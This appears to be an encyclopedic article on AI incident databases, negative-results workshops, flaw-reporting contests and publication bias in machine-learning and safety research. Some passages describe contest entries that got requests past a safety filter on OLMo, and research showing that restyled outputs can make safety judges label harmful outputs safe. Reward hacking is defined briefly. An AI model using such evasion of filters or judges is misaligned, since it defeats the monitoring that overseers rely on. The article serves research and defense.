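# How workshops, incident databases and published negative results have shaped AI safety knowledge

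## What failure venues are and where they came from

A failure venue is a workshop, conference track, contest, list or database meant to record what went wrong or did not work. Artificial intelligence (AI) now has a fair number of them. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive of harms from AI systems in use, and its editors work mainly from news reports. The workshop series "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" (ICBINB) takes papers on machine-learning ideas that looked sound and then failed in practice. Some hacking contests pay people for showing where a model misbehaves. Nearly all of these venues date from 2018 or later, though computer scientists tried to found outlets for failed research as early as 1997.

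The people who built these venues expected that recording a failure would make it less likely to happen again. They usually cite aviation, which has a long archive of crashes and close calls. It is much less clear whether recording failures has had a similar effect in AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm, partly because "failure" covers several different things.

### The basic terms

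A *negative result* is a finding that a method, hypothesis or expected effect did not hold up when tested. Prechelt's 1997 paper *Why We Need an Explicit Forum for Negative Results* describes one from a speech recognition group that asked not to be named. Recognisers of the time worked well only at the speaking rate they were built for, so the group wanted to estimate a speaker's rate first and then pick a matching recogniser. Its system had a separate module for each speech sound. The group expected one module to be confident in the middle of a sound and none to be confident between sounds, so that peaks of uncertainty would mark the transitions and reveal the rate. But the modules were unreliable and produced many false peaks, so the correlation between estimated and actual rate was typically 0.12. The group never published this, and Prechelt expected other groups to try the same approach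 and fail.

A *failure mode* is a recurring way in which a kind of system goes wrong. One example is language models inventing court cases. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) points to two AIID entries in which lawyers filed briefs citing case law that a model had made up. Another failure mode is *reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, in which a system scores well on the measure used to train or test it without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

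An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system is implicated in alleged harm or near harm. In one early entry in the AI Incident Database (AIID), police arrested a man after machine translation rendered his "good morning" post on social media as "attack them". A system can be implicated without being the main cause. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Editors do not rule on whether the allegation is true.

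A *hazard* is a circumstance in which an AI system could plausibly cause harm but has not yet done so. For example, researchers have shown that small alterations to a street sign can fool image classifiers. This is a hazard as long as it hasn't caused a crash. The AIID calls hazards "issues", a term that *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced after a backlog of such reports had built up in the review queue. The contentious ones included at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians, which the editors were holding back until someone documented a misidentification. One could equally argue that the system's existence already harmed people's privacy, in which case the incident had happened long before.

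A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In one of Atherton and McGregor's examples, a bank employee steps in just as the victim of a voice-cloning scam is about to transfer money. They require that something outside the system prevent the harm. A worker cutting the power to a dangerously moving robot therefore counts as a near miss, but a robot detecting the fault and shutting itself down usually doesn't, because its safeguard worked.

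A *flaw report* is a structured account of a model behaving contrary to its documentation or intended use, whether or not harm followed. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues ran a contest for such reports on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI that came with WildGuard, a filter for blocking harmful requests. Getting one harmful answer out of OLMo was not enough to show a flaw, because language models are probabilistic and a single bad answer may only reflect a known error rate. To win one of the larger prizes, participants had to show that the model systematically departed from its documented behavior, for instance that a whole class of requests got past the filter.

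Organisations draw these lines in different places. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, reserves "incident" for actual harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, list the kinds: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. They put near misses under hazards, whereas the AIID counts them as incidents. Applied to three of the examples above, the two sets of definitions give this:

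| Event | AIID | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| A mistranslated greeting leads to an arrest | Incident | Incident |
| A bank employee stops a transfer to a voice-cloning scammer | Incident | Hazard |
| Researchers fool an image classifier with an altered street sign | Issue | Hazard |

So counts of "incidents" from the two sources are not directly comparable. "Flaw" is broader than either term. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, use it for any condition or behaviour that lets a system violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not there was malice or has been any harm so far.

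### Four types of venue

Negative-result workshops and tracks review submitted papers, but their organisers disagree about how much explanation a failure needs. Prechelt wanted a promising starting point, a failure that became apparent only at the evaluation stage, a real danger that someone else would try the same thing, and at least part of the cause. *Critiquing and Correcting Trends in Machine Learning*, the call for a 2018 workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, let authors leave the cause open if they could show why the result mattered. In *The Third Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP*, Tafreshi, Sedoc and colleagues (2022) invited a still wider range of results. These included trivial baselines that do suspiciously well, results that shift with the hardware or the random starting values, and studies in which researchers remove a component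 from a published model and find that it contributed something other than its inventors reported. In the first paper in the proceedings, for example, Ding, Martinkus and colleagues tested several methods for spreading a language model's internal representations more evenly. Earlier papers had credited these methods with small gains, but Ding, Martinkus and colleagues found no consistent improvement across models and tasks.

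Lists are the least formal type. One person collects examples of a failure mode, or of AI failures in general, in a shared document and decides what to include. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, mentions three general lists, by Catherine Olsson, Patrick Hall and Charlie Pownall, who worked in technology, law and reputation management. He admired the lists but thought they were hard to use, because a developer had to page through links to find something relevant and each list reflected one person's view of what counted. Olsson, Hall and Pownall all later contributed incidents to the AIID.

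Incident databases record events, often from news coverage. In the AI Incident Database (AIID), a news article is a "report", and editors attach it to a numbered incident. When the database opened, 18 reports on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes shared one incident number. Editors reject general product criticism, and a wrong chatbot answer that nobody relied on usually counts as an issue at most, not an incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) names two prominent databases that people actively maintain, the AIID and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). Both rely mainly on news and trade media, and both let the public submit cases for editors to review. The OECD's monitor instead uses a commercial service to gather the world's news, and since November 2024 language models have sorted the AI stories into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, according to the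 OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

Contests pay people to find failures. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues ran one in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, where 495 participants prepared 200 flaw reports in two days and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. A panel judged each report on whether the problem was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model's documentation. The last test only works if the documentation makes claims, so the organisers had deliberately written claims the model could not meet.

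Companies also run permanent channels where outsiders can report faults, and some pay for reports. These channels are harder to call venues because a report may never become public. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, including those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Anthropic and Google forms accepted only security-type vulnerabilities in the company's own products, and OpenAI split its intake between two forms. The AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD accepted hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents involving any system. The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. A researcher who finds one fault in several companies' models therefore has to describe it several times in different formats.

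### From 1997 to 2026

Prechelt's forum was a permanent section of an online computer science journal. In April 2006, Nastase and Szpakowicz (2006), in *Journal of Interesting Negative Results*, announced a separate journal for natural language processing and machine learning, complaining of a "palpable bias towards positive results" at every existing outlet. The American AI society AAAI held meetings called "What Went Wrong and Why" in 2006 and 2008. The journal produced one issue, in 2008, and then submissions stalled. In *be positive about the negative (JINR plug inside)*, Nastase and Szpakowicz (2010) joked that the field must have had a splendid year, since nobody had any interesting failures to report. They noted hopefully that the 2010 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main conference in language processing, had opened a category for negative results.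 According to Tafreshi and colleagues, that category also drew so few papers that the conference did not continue it.

The next attempts were workshops at big conferences. The 2018 NeurIPS workshop had tracks for bad practices, flawed intuitions and negative results, and its organisers wanted a venue for work that "might otherwise go unpublished". The programme in NeurIPS's *Call for Papers* (2018) included a talk on surprising negative results for a game-playing method and Cynthia Rudin's plea to stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions. The next year's Retrospectives workshop asked researchers to be "as open and honest about [their] past work as possible" (NeurIPS, 2019).

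ICBINB followed on 12 December 2020, also at NeurIPS. Its eight organisers included Finale Doshi-Velez and Hanna Wallach, who had sat on the 2018 panel, and Jessica Forde, who had presented there. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Better!*, Forde, Ruiz and colleagues asked contributors to share a beautiful idea, say why it should work, and hypothesise why it does not. They limited the first workshop to probabilistic machine learning because researchers in that area keep their modelling assumptions, inference method and model checks separate, which makes it easier to find the step where an idea failed.

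The AIID developed over the same two years but had different origins. Sean McGregor, an AI researcher, recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that he started work on it in late 2018. He worked first with the Partnership on AI, a body that technology companies fund and govern jointly with civil society groups, and later through his own nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. The database opened to the public in November 2020. In the founding paper, McGregor complained that AI had no "collective memory" of its failures, so companies kept repeating them.

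McGregor had two models in mind. The first was aviation's shared safety record, in which investigators separate accidents, which involve deaths or substantial damage, from incidents, which only raise the risk of an accident. A cockpit fire is an incident if the crew puts it out quickly and an accident if it burns them. McGregor credits this record with part of an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. The second model was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which gives every publicly known software vulnerability a number so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one.

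The AIID adopted aviation's numbering but could not reproduce its investigations. Aviation records draw on flight logs and months of expert work, and in the United States aviation accidents must always be reported. An AIID record depends on what a journalist could find out, which seldom includes the technical cause. This difference greatly affects how far we can expect AI to repeat aviation's experience.

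Governments became involved later, and in January 2023 the OECD formalised an expert group on AI incidents to develop the monitor and a common reporting framework. It published its definitions in May 2024. In April 2026 NeurIPS (2026) made "Negative Results" one of five contribution types in its main track, with a high bar for significance and originality. The idea of publishing negative results took about eight years to move from workshops to the main programme, or 29 years counting from Prechelt.

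### Why outside the main conferences

Prechelt blamed the way computer scientists judge each other's work. A 1994 study he cites classed about three quarters of a random sample of articles as engineering work, which aims to solve a practical problem. By that standard, an attempt that solves nothing hardly counts as a contribution. Looking back in *The Forum for Negative Results (FNR)* in 2012, Prechelt argued that without an explicit call for negative results, they would be disguised as successes or left unpublished. The problem later grew worse in machine learning because of benchmarks, the shared tests on which a new method is supposed to beat the old ones. Tafreshi and colleagues think the focus on benchmark gains discourages research that starts from a hypothesis.

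Rapid growth may have made matters worse. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, suggest that the field's expansion left too few reviewers and that researchers stood to gain more from citations, attention and start-ups than from careful scholarship, though they offer these only as possible causes. An overworked reviewer can easily check whether a score improved, but a paper reporting no improvement takes more thought to judge.

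Even so, ACL did invite papers about failures in 2010, but almost nobody submitted one. A workshop is less demanding for everyone involved. The 2018 call set a length of three or four pages for a negative result, and the audience had chosen to be there. The language-processing workshop received 43 submissions in 2022, but the field had also grown enormously by then, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from a shift in attitude.

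Incidents are recorded outside the research literature for more mundane reasons. A mistranslated greeting has no method or author, so it isn't a research result, and McGregor was writing chiefly for product managers, risk officers and engineers. The mixed membership of his sponsor, the Partnership on AI, also shaped the design. The Partnership had once considered endorsing a Google competition meant to reduce bias in image classifiers, but gave up because its members could not agree on whether anyone should be improving computer vision of people at all. So McGregor built an archive that would hold conflicting reports side by side and left the interpretation to others. Even so, incident reporting and research publishing are becoming less separate. Longpre and colleagues published their design for a shared flaw-reporting form in the proceedings of ICML, another leading machine-learning conference.

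### Earlier warning, uptake and incentives

Testing whether failure venues recorded harms before mainstream conferences did requires comparing when a harm first appeared in a failure venue with when it first appeared in a main-conference paper. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to file an incident under the day it happened, so an entry added in 2020 about an arrest in 2017 is dated 2017. Only the date of submission or publication can therefore show that a failure venue was earlier. Because the databases draw on press reports, a journalist has usually reported a harm before they record it, so the fair comparison is with researchers.

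*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw incident count reflects how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. A rise in the count could come from any of the three, so rising totals can't replace dates in tracing where failure venues came from.

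*Uptake* means a traceable change in research, product or policy that followed a failure recorded in one of these venues. The best evidence is a document in which the company or researcher concerned cites the record and describes what changed. A fix that arrives soon afterwards without mentioning the record is weaker evidence, because the company may have learned of the problem elsewhere. Founders' own claims of uptake need checking. For example, McGregor (2026) writes that the OECD built its reporting framework on foundations the AIID had helped to lay. The OECD's paper partly supports this, since Perset and Aranda thank him for feedback and credit initial research and drafting to Kevin Paeth, his co-author on the AIID's definitions.

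Why failures go unpublished is the hardest of the three questions to study, because people who withhold a failure rarely explain themselves in public. The strongest evidence would come from an experiment in which reviewers see the same study with different outcomes, or from a contest or law that changes what people stand to gain or lose by reporting. Testimony also helps, though readers need to consider who is speaking. McGregor (2026) attributes much of the companies' silence to fear of lawsuits. In 1997, Prechelt had already encountered another explanation, that knowing why something failed is a competitive advantage nobody will give away. He thought this was untrue of most of computer science, except in narrow, fast-moving areas where many groups work on the same problems with similar methods and only success counts. That exception describes the leading AI companies today fairly well.

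## Theory: what a field loses when only successes are published

Researchers set up negative-result workshops to counter *publication bias*, the tendency for a study's result to affect its chance of publication. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) used a simple model to show how much damage this bias can do in medicine. The model applies to any field that tests many ideas. It assumes that every idea either works or doesn't, and that a test can miss an idea that works or report success for one that doesn't.

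### How false successes pile up

Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas for improving a language model, and 100 of them work. Each test has 80% power, meaning it detects a working idea 80% of the time, and a 5% false-positive rate, meaning it gives a positive result for a useless idea 5% of the time. The tests find 80 of the 100 working ideas but also give positive results for 45 of the 900 useless ones. If researchers publish only successes, readers see 125 papers, and 45 of them (36%) are wrong, even though nobody cheated or made a mistake.

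The general formula for the share of published successes that are right is

(power × R) / (power × R + false-positive rate)

where R is the ratio of working to useless ideas, here 1 to 9.

Now suppose five teams independently try every idea, and the field believes an idea works as soon as one team publishes a success. Nearly all the working ideas succeed somewhere. A useless idea now has five chances to succeed by luck, so the probability that at least one team reports success is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The literature therefore contains 100 working ideas and about 204 useless ones, so 67% of the ideas reported to work do not. Ioannidis concluded that findings are less reliable in fashionable fields, where many teams study the same questions. In 2005, he also gave AI methods as an example of analysis in which people were still experimenting and reported only the "best" results.

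If all five teams published whatever they found, readers could count the failures too. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, extended the model to cover this. Applied to the same 1,000 ideas, their approach gives:

| Teams reporting success | Ideas that work | Ideas that don't | Share that don't work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 696 | nearly 100% |
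| One of five | 1 | 183 | over 99% |
| Two of five | 5 | 19 | 79% |
| Three or more | 94 | 1 | 1% |

A single success justifies 64% confidence in an idea if nobody else has tried it, but less than 1% if four other teams tried it and failed. Readers who see only the success cannot tell whether other teams failed.

More testing doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models readers who update their belief after each published test, unaware that failures are less likely to be published. With the error rates above, these readers multiply their odds that an idea works by 16 after a published success and divide them by 4.75 after a published failure. If every success is published but fewer than about 9% of failures are, the published record will on average push readers towards believing in an idea that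 doesn't work, however many tests researchers run.

Real publication rates can come close to that. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator, which found that researchers published 37 of 38 positive trials as positive but only 3 of 24 negative trials as negative. They published another 5 negative trials as positive. These rates could be calculated because the regulator had a list of the trials. Machine learning has no such list of experiments, so nobody can calculate the equivalent rates.

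Goodman and Greenland (2007) criticized the model in a comment that reused Ioannidis's title, *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. They agreed that false findings were more common than many people thought, but called his proof partly circular because his assumptions made every study weak evidence. Ioannidis (2007) replied under the same title that even without bias, most findings outside large trials would probably be false. The model's error rates depend heavily on how many of the tested ideas work. If half do, 6% of published successes are wrong when one team tests each idea, and 18% of the ideas reported to work are useless when five teams do. Nobody has measured this proportion for machine learning, so the earlier figures of 36% and 67% illustrate how the bias works and are not estimates for the field.

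*Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) treats publication bias as just the ordinary false-positive rate of statistical testing, which can be calculated like any other error. That explains the 36% but not the rise to 67%, because each team's test is as reliable as before and readers can't correct for failures they don't know about.

### The best of twenty variants

In machine learning, the filtering often happens inside one team. Researchers usually compare methods by their benchmark scores, which vary by chance, for instance with the random numbers used to start training. Suppose a team tries 20 variants of a method, none of which helps, and chance shifts each score independently, following a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The best variant will still appear to gain about 1.9 points on average, and the team will write up that one.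 The best of 5 variants would appear to gain about 1.2 points, and the best of 100 about 2.5.

*HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) describes a practice it calls "grad student descent", after gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks. A supervisor has several students try changes to a model until one of them produces a publishable gain, and then the team thinks of an explanation. Presenting that explanation as if it had been the original hypothesis is called HARKing, from "hypothesising after the results are known". It makes the result look much stronger, because readers think they are seeing one prediction that came true and not the luckiest of many attempts.

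Some evidence suggests that gains of this kind are common. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of contests on Kaggle, where people compete to build the most accurate model. In several contests, the winner's margin was smaller than the noise in the scoring. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a review of 82 articles on using machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. In 93% of the articles, the researchers claimed to beat standard numerical methods, but 79% of those claims relied on a weak baseline (the older method used for comparison).

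A team can guard against this by giving the baseline the same 20 tries, which reduces the expected gain to zero. It can also rerun the winning variant with new random numbers. If the luck came from the particular test questions, though, it will need a new test set. Both precautions use computing time and tend to make the result less impressive, so a team competing for publication has little reason to take them.

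### Three proposals

Gencoglu and colleagues want reviewers to accept or reject a study before it has any results. Researchers would submit a hypothesis and a plan for the experiments, reviewers would suggest improvements, and if they accepted the plan, the paper would be published whatever the outcome. Psychology already has a similar format, called Registered Reports. Lee cites a comparison in which 96% of 152 standard psychology papers reported positive results, against 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Part of that gap may arise because researchers choose Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses. Gencoglu and colleagues concede that machine learning may not have enough good reviewers to handle every paper this way.

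Karl and colleagues would keep ordinary peer review but ask reviewers to stop treating a better score as the main sign of a good paper. They admit that conferences had rejected some of their own papers for uncompetitive results. They argue that a high score is little evidence of practical value, and cite a review of 2,212 studies on detecting or predicting COVID-19 with machine learning. The review team examined the 62 most promising studies in detail and found no model fit for clinical use. Karl and colleagues also think that rewarding scores favours teams with the most computing power and discourages risky ideas. They compare a field that hides its failures to a learning algorithm that never receives negative feedback, because different teams keep spending money on the same failed approaches.

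Karl and colleagues separate new methods that fail to beat existing ones from existing methods that turn out to be worse than people thought. Their best examples of useful negative results are both about existing methods. In 1994 Bengio and colleagues explained why the networks then used for sequences had trouble learning long-range patterns, and a new design in 1997 dealt with the problem. Two decades later researchers found that tiny changes to an image could fool a classifier, and a research area grew up around that weakness. But Karl and colleagues acknowledge that papers like these already get published more easily than papers about new methods that failed. The case for publishing those failures rests more on the effort it is expected to save than on examples of progress.

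*Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) is about errors already in print. Journals can attach corrections to a paper or retract it, but the big machine-learning conferences mostly leave this to the paper's own authors. Critics therefore resort to blogs and social media. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher found that the inventors of a new training method had compared it with a badly tuned baseline. He never wrote this up outside Twitter because he thought the field wouldn't value a paper about it. In another example, an online journal published a critique of a well-known paper, but the critique has had 2% as many citations as the original.

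The proposed track would have its own review standards, link each critique to the paper it criticises, and give the original authors a chance to respond. Jessica Forde of the ICBINB workshops is one of the proposers. A year later, NeurIPS adopted something similar but narrower. It gave the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which invites researchers to repeat published experiments, an official track at the December 2026 conference. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) calls failures to reproduce a result just as valuable as confirmations.

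Repeating an experiment won't catch every error, however. Researchers had predicted in several papers that AI models would quickly deteriorate if they learned from text written by earlier models. Their experiments were repeatable, but they discarded all the human-written data at each generation. When critics, including several of Schaeffer's co-authors, kept that data in the training set, they saw little or no deterioration.

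### Objections and replies

A method can fail because of a bug or careless tuning, so a failed experiment is not always evidence against the idea behind it. Karl and colleagues reply that successes have the same weakness, since a small gain may come from a lucky setting or a hand-picked dataset. They want reviewers to insist on careful experiments and open code in both cases. But if a team publishes a false success, other people will try the method and may discover the problem. A false failure discourages them from trying it, so the bug could go unnoticed for years.

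Critiques can also contain bugs. Schaeffer and colleagues mention researchers who reported that a defence against doctored images did not work, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise the claim. One partial remedy is to label failures by type. Lee suggests separating flawed experiments, sound experiments that found nothing, and cases where nobody can tell which occurred. A reader could then treat a failure in the last group as a reason to try again more carefully. Nobody has yet tested whether people can apply these labels consistently.

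There is no end of ideas that don't work, so the NeurIPS (2026) reviewer guidelines require a "Negative Results" paper to contradict a popular belief and change how people approach an important question. One of the model papers NeurIPS lists is a 2016 study showing that the usual explanations for why simpler models cope with new data did not explain why neural networks do. The study did not have to supply a better explanation, and the guidelines don't require a fix either.

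This keeps out trivial failures but gives up much of the benefit in the five-team example, where readers needed to see every trial. A track for surprising failures can overturn a mistaken belief, but it doesn't show how many teams tried an idea and got nowhere. The field would need a public register of experiments for that, and Karl and colleagues report that registering studies in advance has not caught on in machine learning. They suggest an easier step: encouraging researchers to say in an ordinary paper what else they tried. They would not want reviewers to reward this, because some researchers might then invent failures. Even a count of the variants tried would let readers discount a 1.9-point gain.

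Readers' time is limited. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track received 21,575 submissions and accepted 5,290. Lee argues that leaving failures unpublished used to be sensible, because finding a record of someone else's failure could take longer than repeating the experiment. Language models can now search such records in seconds. Even so, Lee opposes publishing every failure, because many careless reports could be worse than publishing none.

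AI search may also help less than expected. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, points out that researchers often leave negative findings out of titles and abstracts, so a search built around a hypothesis tends to return the studies that support it. An AI system that then summarises those studies and proposes new experiments could pass the bias on. Chauhan estimates that a chain of such steps roughly doubles the original distortion, but calculated this figure by multiplying three assumed factors and did not measure it in a working system.

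The last objection is that a paper explaining how a safeguard fails may teach people to get around it. This hardly applies to a new method that never worked, because nobody relies on it. For systems in use, the ethics code in the NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook says that researchers who expose a vulnerability should follow the owner's disclosure procedure, which normally gives the owner time to fix it before publication. This works well when there is one owner and a fix exists, but it is harder when the same weakness affects many companies' models or nobody knows how to remove it. Researchers may then have to publish the finding without explaining how to exploit it. Keeping quiet altogether is also risky, since attackers may find the weakness on their own while users go on trusting the safeguard.

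### What makes a negative result informative

The model also implies that the first requirement for a failure to be worth reading about is a prior reason to expect success, such as a theory, an earlier positive result or widespread use. In the first example, a failed test raises the probability that an idea is useless only from 90% to 98%, and most readers would have ignored the idea anyway. If the idea had an even chance of working, the same failure raises that probability from 50% to 83%, which could change what people do next.

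The experiment must also have had enough power to detect a real effect. If the test would have caught a working idea only 20% of the time, a failure raises the probability that an even-chance idea doesn't work from 50% to just 54%. Small experiments, noisy scores and bugs all reduce power. A researcher can check that the test was sensitive enough by running it on a method already known to work.

Third, the baseline should be properly tuned. A weak baseline mostly creates false successes, but a comparison can also be unfair to the new method if a team spends months tuning the old one and only an afternoon tuning the new one. Someone refuting a published gain needs to show that both methods had the same number of tuning attempts.

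Knowing why a method failed lets readers apply the result beyond the original dataset. If the cause was noisy training labels, for example, anyone with noisy labels can expect the same problem. Karl and colleagues would accept an informed guess and some open questions when a full explanation isn't possible. That seems reasonable, since some well-run experiments fail for reasons nobody understands yet, and requiring a full explanation would keep them from being published.

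### Why a false success costs more in safety

If researchers wrongly believe that a method improves accuracy, the people who adopt it will usually notice that nothing has improved, after losing some time and money. A useless safeguard can go unnoticed for much longer, because a filter that stops nothing looks fine until someone attacks it. Meanwhile, the developer may have released a more dangerous model or dropped another protection because it trusted the filter.

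Bad safeguards are also easier to approve by mistake than bad methods. A safeguard often passes when testers fail to break it, so a weak test lets bad ones through, whereas a weak test of a new method tends to miss good ideas because the method normally has to show an improvement. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed safeguards work, and testers break 80% of the other 900. The 100 good safeguards pass along with 180 bad ones, so 64% of those that pass don't work. If testers break only half of the bad ones, the figure rises to 82%.

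Schaeffer and colleagues give an example from privacy research. A paper that won an award at a leading conference in 2022 presented a method for condensing training data that was supposed to protect the privacy of the people in it. Carlini and colleagues then found that the method gave no more privacy than a naive alternative. Anyone who had relied on the paper in the meantime could have exposed personal data without knowing it. Carlini had a more basic complaint about InstaHide, another privacy scheme. Its inventors called it private without defining the term, so no attack could prove them wrong. The organisers of the OLMo contest avoided this problem by writing down specific claims for participants to test.

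*Reproducibility* (2025) warns that without published negative results, policymakers poorly understand the limits of AI systems. A regulator who reads only about successful safeguards could easily write rules that depend on safeguards that don't work.

All this suggests a lower bar for reporting failures of safeguards that people already rely on. NeurIPS requires a negative result to be surprising, which makes sense when readers are looking for new ideas. But a hospital using a safety filter needs to know that the filter fails, even if every specialist expected it to. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP is closer to this standard, since its 2026 list of useful results includes methods that still produce what they were supposed to prevent. False alarms can also do harm, because a developer might abandon a safeguard that works. It therefore makes sense to warn a safeguard's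 users early, but to require a careful repeat of the test before anyone gives it up.

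## What negative-result workshops and tracks have published

ICBINB held six workshops between December 2020 and April 2026. Their subject moved from probabilistic modelling to the failures of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots.

| Date | Conference | Subject | PMLR volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | NeurIPS | Theory and practice in probabilistic machine learning | 137 |
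| December 2021 | NeurIPS | "Beautiful" ideas that should have worked | 163 |
| December 2022 | NeurIPS | Refuting hypotheses about deep learning by experiment | 187 |
| December 2023 | NeurIPS | Failure modes of foundation models | 239 |
| April 2025 | ICLR | Deep learning in real-world use | 296 |
| April 2026 | ICLR | Where LLMs need to improve | Undecided when the call went out |

PMLR is the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*, an online series that keeps conference and workshop papers permanently. ICLR is another of the field's leading conferences. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models that other people adapt to their own tasks.

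The organisers of the *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* workshops have kept making much the same complaint. In the abstract for the 2021 NeurIPS workshop, *I (Still) Can't Believe It's Not Better*, they objected to judging ideas by their immediate usefulness and their scores. In their 2023 call, they set "slow science" against "leaderboard-ism". They added safety later, listing the safety and reliability of deployed models among the failures of interest in the 2025 workshop description. In 2026 they made alignment a separate topic and asked for failures in safety tuning, weak resistance to attack, and models whose goals drift after release.

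ICBINB's organisers also gave a practical reason for the 2026 theme. Ideally, someone who finds a weakness in an LLM would fix it, but academic researchers often lack the computing power, and the organisers thought that a paper describing an unfixed weakness was hard to publish. This problem is common in safety research, where many of the people who find faults in a company's model cannot retrain it.

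### What gets into the permanent record

The first ICBINB workshop accepted 34 papers, but only 16 of them appear in the PMLR proceedings. Reviewers nominated papers for the proceedings based on scientific rigour, and ICBINB instructed them in its guidelines to reward understanding and transparency over high performance. The 2022 volume contains 7 papers, and the 2025 volume contains 14.

Authors often keep a workshop paper out of the proceedings to submit a longer version elsewhere, so a paper's absence from these volumes doesn't mean it was weak. The 2026 call promised authors that option whether or not there was a PMLR volume. Two of the 2020 papers most closely related to safety were kept out for this reason.

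*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, by Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, appeared at ICLR in 2021. They found that letting a classifier decline to answer when it is unsure can raise its average accuracy while widening the accuracy gap between groups of people. The finding matters in fields such as medicine and lending, where this kind of selective classification looks like an obvious safeguard.

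The other, by Le Lan and Dinh, was *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, published in a journal in 2021. Many systems for spotting unusual inputs learn how probable each kind of input is, then flag the improbable ones. Le Lan and Dinh pointed out that probability density depends on the units and coordinates used to describe the data. Suppose most readings from a sensor lie near zero and a few lie far out. Stretching the crowded part of the scale and squeezing the sparse part can spread the readings evenly. This change can be reversed, so no information is lost, but every reading now has the same density and the detector has nothing to flag. Even a model that had learned the densities perfectly could therefore miss the anomalies.

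Neither paper is in the first workshop's PMLR volume, so anyone who judged the workshop by that volume would miss them. Readers who followed the papers' citations would probably credit ICLR and the journal instead of the workshop. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP is easier to follow because its proceedings go into the ACL Anthology, the standard archive for language-processing research. It received 43 submissions in 2022, which suggests that it is a fairly small venue.

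### How much of it concerns safety

Of the 14 papers in the 2025 proceedings, one (7%) is clearly about AI safety. Two more are relevant to it, one about attacks on image classifiers and one about how the wording of a task affects a language model's decisions. A more generous count that includes them gives 21%. A paper on detecting car fires in enclosed parking areas concerns safety in the everyday sense, but it is about a camera system that confuses fire with smoke.

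*Know Thy Judge*, by Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), is a clear example of a negative result. It tested safety judges, which are models that label another model's output harmful or safe. Developers use judges to score safety benchmarks, run automated attacks on their own models, and block harmful answers from reaching users. Eiras and colleagues changed the style of the outputs and measured the false-negative rate, the share of harmful outputs that a judge labels safe. On the same dataset, the rate rose by as much as 0.24. When they altered outputs to deceive the judges, some judges labeled every harmful output safe.

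An error like this distorts other people's results. Suppose attackers actually succeed against a model 40% of the time, and the judge misses 10% of harmful outputs. Ignoring false alarms, the measured success rate is 36%. If the model then adopts a different style and the judge misses 34%, the measured rate falls to about 26%. The developer will see a ten-point improvement, although the model is as dangerous as before. This is the danger described in the theory, a weak test of a safeguard, and researchers who rely on the same judge would all make the same mistake.

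In the second paper, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (2025) found, more reassuringly, that black-box attacks on image classifiers were less effective than earlier researchers had reported. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the classifier and works out how to fool it by sending altered pictures and looking at the answers. Earlier researchers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but had often tested models on their own machines. Wu and colleagues attacked commercial cloud services directly, and blamed the discrepancy on several common mistakes in the earlier experiments.

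Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner had reported similar good news at ICBINB in 2022. They studied systems that learn a new category from a handful of examples. An attacker who controls those examples could design them to work together, which should do more damage than altering each one separately. But when they tested the examples on a different model from the one they were designed for, the coordinated set worked no better than independently altered examples. They tried remedies based on two possible explanations, and neither helped. Researchers have little reason to publish disappointing attacks, but such results are useful to defenders deciding what to spend money on.

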